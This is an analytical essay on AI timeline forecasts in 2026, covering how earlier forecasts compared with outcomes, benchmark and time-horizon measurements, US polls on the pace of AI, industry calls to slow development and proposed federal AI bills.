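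Its forecasts of time horizons are harder to explain. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Yet the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply that each doubling would then take more than two years. Perhaps the experts expected progress to slow sharply, doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure it, or answered each question without comparing it with the other. METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Mythos before the survey closed.

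The panel's strict definition of AGI can't fully explain its disagreement with the AI Futures Project. That group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as the panel's in most respects. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

### How earlier forecasts did

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by researchers, superforecasters, company leaders, the public and himself. All but the company leaders had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public were the least accurate.

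| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparently solved in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
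| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Little effect so far (most forecasters) | Little effect so far |

The largest error was in mathematics. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, as examples of the kind of problem it meant. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If so, this took less than two years, when the median researcher had expected about 29. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to forecast something like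 this. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems whose answers somebody already knows, as in FrontierMath, and finding a new idea. He had also expected slower progress on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and AI came within three points of that in 2026.

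He gives two reasons for his slow forecasts. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. The faster progress did continue. Second, he misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% and the rate of improvement stays steady, the score is more likely to rise later from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time than from 10% to 12%.

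*AI 2027* did better than most forecasts, although people often cite it as an example of exaggeration. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, one would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time. The forecasters were grading their own work, but anyone can check the revenue figures.

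Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too early. Todd found that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By that autumn, this was true of many teams at Anthropic, according to the company, but not of the software industry as a whole. Elon Musk forecast AGI in 2025 or 2026, and less than a month of that period remains.

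Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning something close to Amodei's "country of geniuses". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers the prediction unlikely to come true and complains that Anthropic named no intermediate steps by which outsiders could judge its progress. There is little reason to assume that Todd's rule works for longer forecasts, since a leader can see what the company will release in six months but not in three years. If the rule did work for them, Amodei's "two or three years" from January 2025 would mean some time between 2027 and 2034.

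### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

These results are less independent than the length of the table suggests. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose, as did time horizons, largely because developers extended the training that had produced o3. Forecasters would have done well or badly on all three depending on whether they expected this training to keep working. A good score over 18 months may therefore reflect one correct judgement.

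Benchmarks also overrepresent work that a computer can check. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it linked to reasoning models. One of the three was an index of only mathematics tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected them to be four times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. A model that METR rated at ten hours might therefore manage 200 hours on the easily checked software tasks and three to five hours on the randomly picked ones.

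The rate of improvement is easier to measure than the level. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's completion times would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

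How much these results should shorten an AGI forecast depends on what the forecaster thought was holding AI back. Suppose a forecaster expected AGI in 20 years because the abilities that benchmarks measure needed that long to improve. If those abilities are improving twice as fast as expected, the forecast falls to ten years. If the forecaster thought half of the 20 years would be needed for abilities that no benchmark measures, such as learning on the job, it falls only to 15. Ege Erdil, who expected AI to do well on benchmarks long before it could replace remote workers, therefore has less reason to shorten his forecast than the researchers who expected AI to prove a famous theorem in 2054.

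That reasoning becomes harder to defend as AI's measured abilities grow. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the faster trend, argues that AGI will arrive in the late 2020s unless the fast pace ends in 2026 or 2027, or AI could reach the top of METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without being AGI. The fast pace has continued so far. People who still expect AGI in the 2040s therefore increasingly have to argue that AI could top these benchmarks without being AGI, and to explain which abilities the benchmarks leave out.

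The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs don't help much in choosing between these views, because nearly everyone expected no large economic effects by now. Erdil expected little effect by 2026, but so did Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

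## 2026: public opinion and politics turn to the pace of AI

In 2016, people who worried about advanced AI had trouble persuading anyone to start preparing for it. By late 2026, people were debating whether enough time was left to prepare, and some of those asking for more time ran the companies building the technology. American public opinion had changed much less. Most Americans had wanted slower AI development since at least the spring of 2025.

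### Polls on the pace of AI

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four views of what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

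Older polls gave similar results. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers one from May 2025, and Fox News published another that December. In the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI.

| Poll | Date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | May 2025 | Build AI slowly and get it right, or quickly with mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
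| Fox News (voters) | December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Pace of AI | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | Pace of AI | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
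| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | What US companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The share of people who said AI is moving too fast was practically the same in Pew's poll (63%) and AP-NORC's (64%), although Anthropic announced Mythos between the two polls and several company leaders called for a slowdown. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's gave an opinion. AP-NORC's figures for "about right" and "too slow" add up to 14 points more than Pew's, so people without a firm view may have chosen those answers. Neither poll supports the idea that the events of 2026 turned the public against fast development.

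The parties may have moved apart, though. In a YouGov poll from the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Different wording could explain some of the wider gap, but President Trump had also come out against a slowdown by the time of the AP-NORC poll. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) attributes his opposition to concern that China would gain an advantage. Slightly less than half the public thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, while about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be.

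### Worry about pace and belief in an early date

None of these questions was about when human-level AI would arrive, and many people think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to AGI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In March, Quinnipiac had also found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Those expectations may have been very low, and the result doesn't show when respondents think human-level AI will arrive.

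In the 2018 survey of Americans that GovAI reported, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist within ten years, under a fairly undemanding definition. AI researchers had recently put their own, stricter version in 2061. Yet more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it, by 41% to 22%, so the public expected advanced AI early without being especially alarmed. In 2026 the public was alarmed, but when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was seven years later than the experts'. These polls give politicians no basis for assuming that the 64% who say AI is moving too fast also expect AGI soon.

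### What AI researchers want

Researchers also seem uneasy about the pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). "Slowing or stopping" covers very different policies, as Quinnipiac's split of 47% and 30% among the public shows. Support for either is also weak evidence about timelines, since a researcher who expects AGI in 2060 can favour a slower pace.

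Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were very different from the usual picture of a field fixated on human extinction. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe might well want to slow AI development and still name misuse or job losses as their biggest worry.

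Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* helps explain why people who expect transformative AI at different times can agree about pace. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The experts' forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Some forecasters, but not all, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, which is close to Oren Etzioni's old argument about canaries.

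### "Pacing the Frontier"

At the end of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who eight months earlier had thought AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

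The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make slowing down possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their premise was that any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind, and that no tools existed to make all of them slow down together.

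The tools for gaining time therefore take time to build, so the lead-time problem applies to them too. People with the shortest forecasts, who want these tools most, have the least reason to expect them in time. If the tools took two years to build, the constant-chance formula would give someone with a ten-year median an 87% chance that they will be ready before the milestone, and someone with an 18-month median a 40% chance. If the work took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the second person's figure would fall below 1%.

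In their own comments, the signatories addressed questions that the shared text had left open. Sutskever thought the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the shared text and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

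Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the companies' recent experience with regulation. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. So the American government could already hold back a finished model from an American company. The statement, however, was about the pace of development inside companies in every country, which is much harder to observe.

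Others did ask for a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal, published by the AI Futures Project earlier in July, to delay superintelligence until 2040. That would give the world about 14 years to prepare, slightly more than Andrej Karpathy's 2025 forecast seemed to allow without any agreement. Five of the six preparations in the earlier comparison took less than 14 years. The proposal also shows how far the group's concerns had moved from forecasting. If governments could enforce a date, the forecast would depend mostly on their decisions.

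### The chief executives and the 60 to 90 days

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had favoured a slower pace for some time. Both said so at the World Economic Forum in January but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, to illustrate how slowly they act.

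Calls to slow AI development grew much stronger in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, and two days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly thought they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to do it. Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

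Support from rival AI companies made a slowdown harder to dismiss but did little to bring it about. Connor Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to achieve than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Both sides in nuclear negotiations at least began by agreeing about what a bomb does, whereas experts may disagree about the risks of AI. As a simple first step, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks are real and how to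 deal with them, and it predicts many contradictory answers.

In November, Amodei proposed American legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The largest developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

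The wait is the part that affects pace most directly. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. A company that did without AI's help during the wait would therefore make 1/1.7, or 59%, of its usual progress. By this rough calculation, a 60-day wait would set it back by 25 days and a 90-day wait by 37. Three 90-day waits a year would delay it by less than four months. The actual delays would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model.

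The delay grows as AI does more of the work. If AI made progress ten times as fast, the same waits would set development back by up to 54 or 81 days. The plan would therefore slow development most at the stage Amodei was worried about. It would give enough time to test a model and perhaps fix any problems found, but not the five years that the EU needed for its AI Act.

Some people thought Anthropic's position was far too weak. On November 18, in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), prominent critics denounced the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who thought an AI takeover was possible within a year, wanted a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Nobody can say whether that would take 90 days or ten years, and this uncertainty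 is the main practical difference between a conditional pause and a wait of fixed length.

### The bills in Congress

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among senior Trump officials after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. They had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws.

In July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national, risk-based framework for developing and deploying advanced models. The bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Bullock thought would do more harm than good as written, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think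 tank that supported the new bill, said it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The bill would still override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models.

By early December there were three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

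- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

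Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. In those 18 months, AI time horizons would grow about sixfold at METR's long-run rate, or 23-fold if they doubled every four months. The delay matters little to someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is ten years away, since the measures would have a 90% chance of starting before it arrived. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On that timeline, the Act, which is the strongest bill before Congress, would probably start too late to affect how companies build one.

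That is an argument for shortening the delay, and perhaps for introducing the simplest measures first. Evaluators, for example, need offices and security clearances more than a finished rulebook. A limit on capability growth is less simple because someone has to decide how to measure that growth, and METR concluded in November that the most relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

### What the critics changed

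Some of the people who argued about timelines in 2025 have since changed their predicted dates, others have changed only their emphasis, and a few have changed neither.

| | In 2025 | In 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns any white-collar job | Superintelligence by 2030 | Date |
| Dario Amodei | "Powerful capabilities" in two or three years | A legal wait before new models help build their successors | Emphasis |
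| Gary Marcus | AGI in about ten years or more | Early warnings made AI companies too powerful | Emphasis |
| David Sacks | "Doomer narratives were wrong" | Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture" | Neither |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | People outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Resilience, not extraordinary controls | Neither |

In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, which means that an industry ends up controlling the rules meant to restrain it. The charge has some force against compulsory assessments and outside testing, which cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic. It is weaker against the 60-to-90-day rule, which would mostly hold back whichever company was in front. It also has little bearing on timelines, because a company can want rules that suit it and still be right about how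 soon they will be needed. METR's estimate for Anthropic bears on Sacks's 2025 argument that no model was pulling away, and a complaint about motives does not rebut that estimate.

Marcus had already changed his date substantially before 2026. The year's results in mathematics went against him, but they weakened his general view less, because proofs are unusually easy to check, unlike most office work. He feared that false alarms would make the public stop listening, but the polls so far show no sign of this. In Pew's February survey, just after a year in which forecasters had pushed their dates back, 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly. People may not have been listening to the forecasts in the first place, and 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

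Narayanan and Kapoor's advice depends least on when AGI arrives. Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids would be worth having whether AGI came in 2028 or never. Their support for openly available models depends much more on the timeline. If AI takes decades to transform society, governments can notice and correct mistakes as they go. If Christiano is right, they would have less than a year to learn whether a policy of openness adopted in 2026 was working. After the results of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor need to explain why strong AGI within a decade should still be unlikely.
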